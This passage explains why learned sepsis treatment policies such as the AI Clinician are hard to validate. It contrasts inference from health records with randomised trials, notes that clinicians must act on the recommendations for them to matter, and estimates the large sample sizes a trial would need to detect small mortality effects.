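Researchers can use records to determine what clinicians did, how patients with similar recorded conditions fared, and which recommendations have too few matching cases to evaluate. In their later *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. To conclude from comparisons of similar patients that a policy would save lives, researchers must assume that the records include every important reason for the clinicians' choices.

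A randomised trial doesn't need this assumption. It assigns patients to treatments at random, so the groups are alike on average even in respects that nobody recorded. It can also test the advice together with the clinicians who receive it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) repeats an estimate that systems like the AI Clinician could reduce sepsis mortality from around 13 to around 5 per cent, but points out that recommendations matter only if clinicians act on them. In an experiment described in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, clinicians saw the AI Clinician's doses for 24 patient scenarios. Such a study can measure how advice changes prescriptions, but a trial would be needed to show whether the new prescriptions help patients.

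Trials need many patients to detect small effects. If changing the timing of vasopressin lowered mortality from 40 to 38 per cent, a trial with individual randomisation would need about 9,300 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size could compare two strategies, but a learned policy with 750 states contains hundreds of separate recommendations. Researchers can't test each one in a trial, so they still have to use the records to choose which few changes to try.
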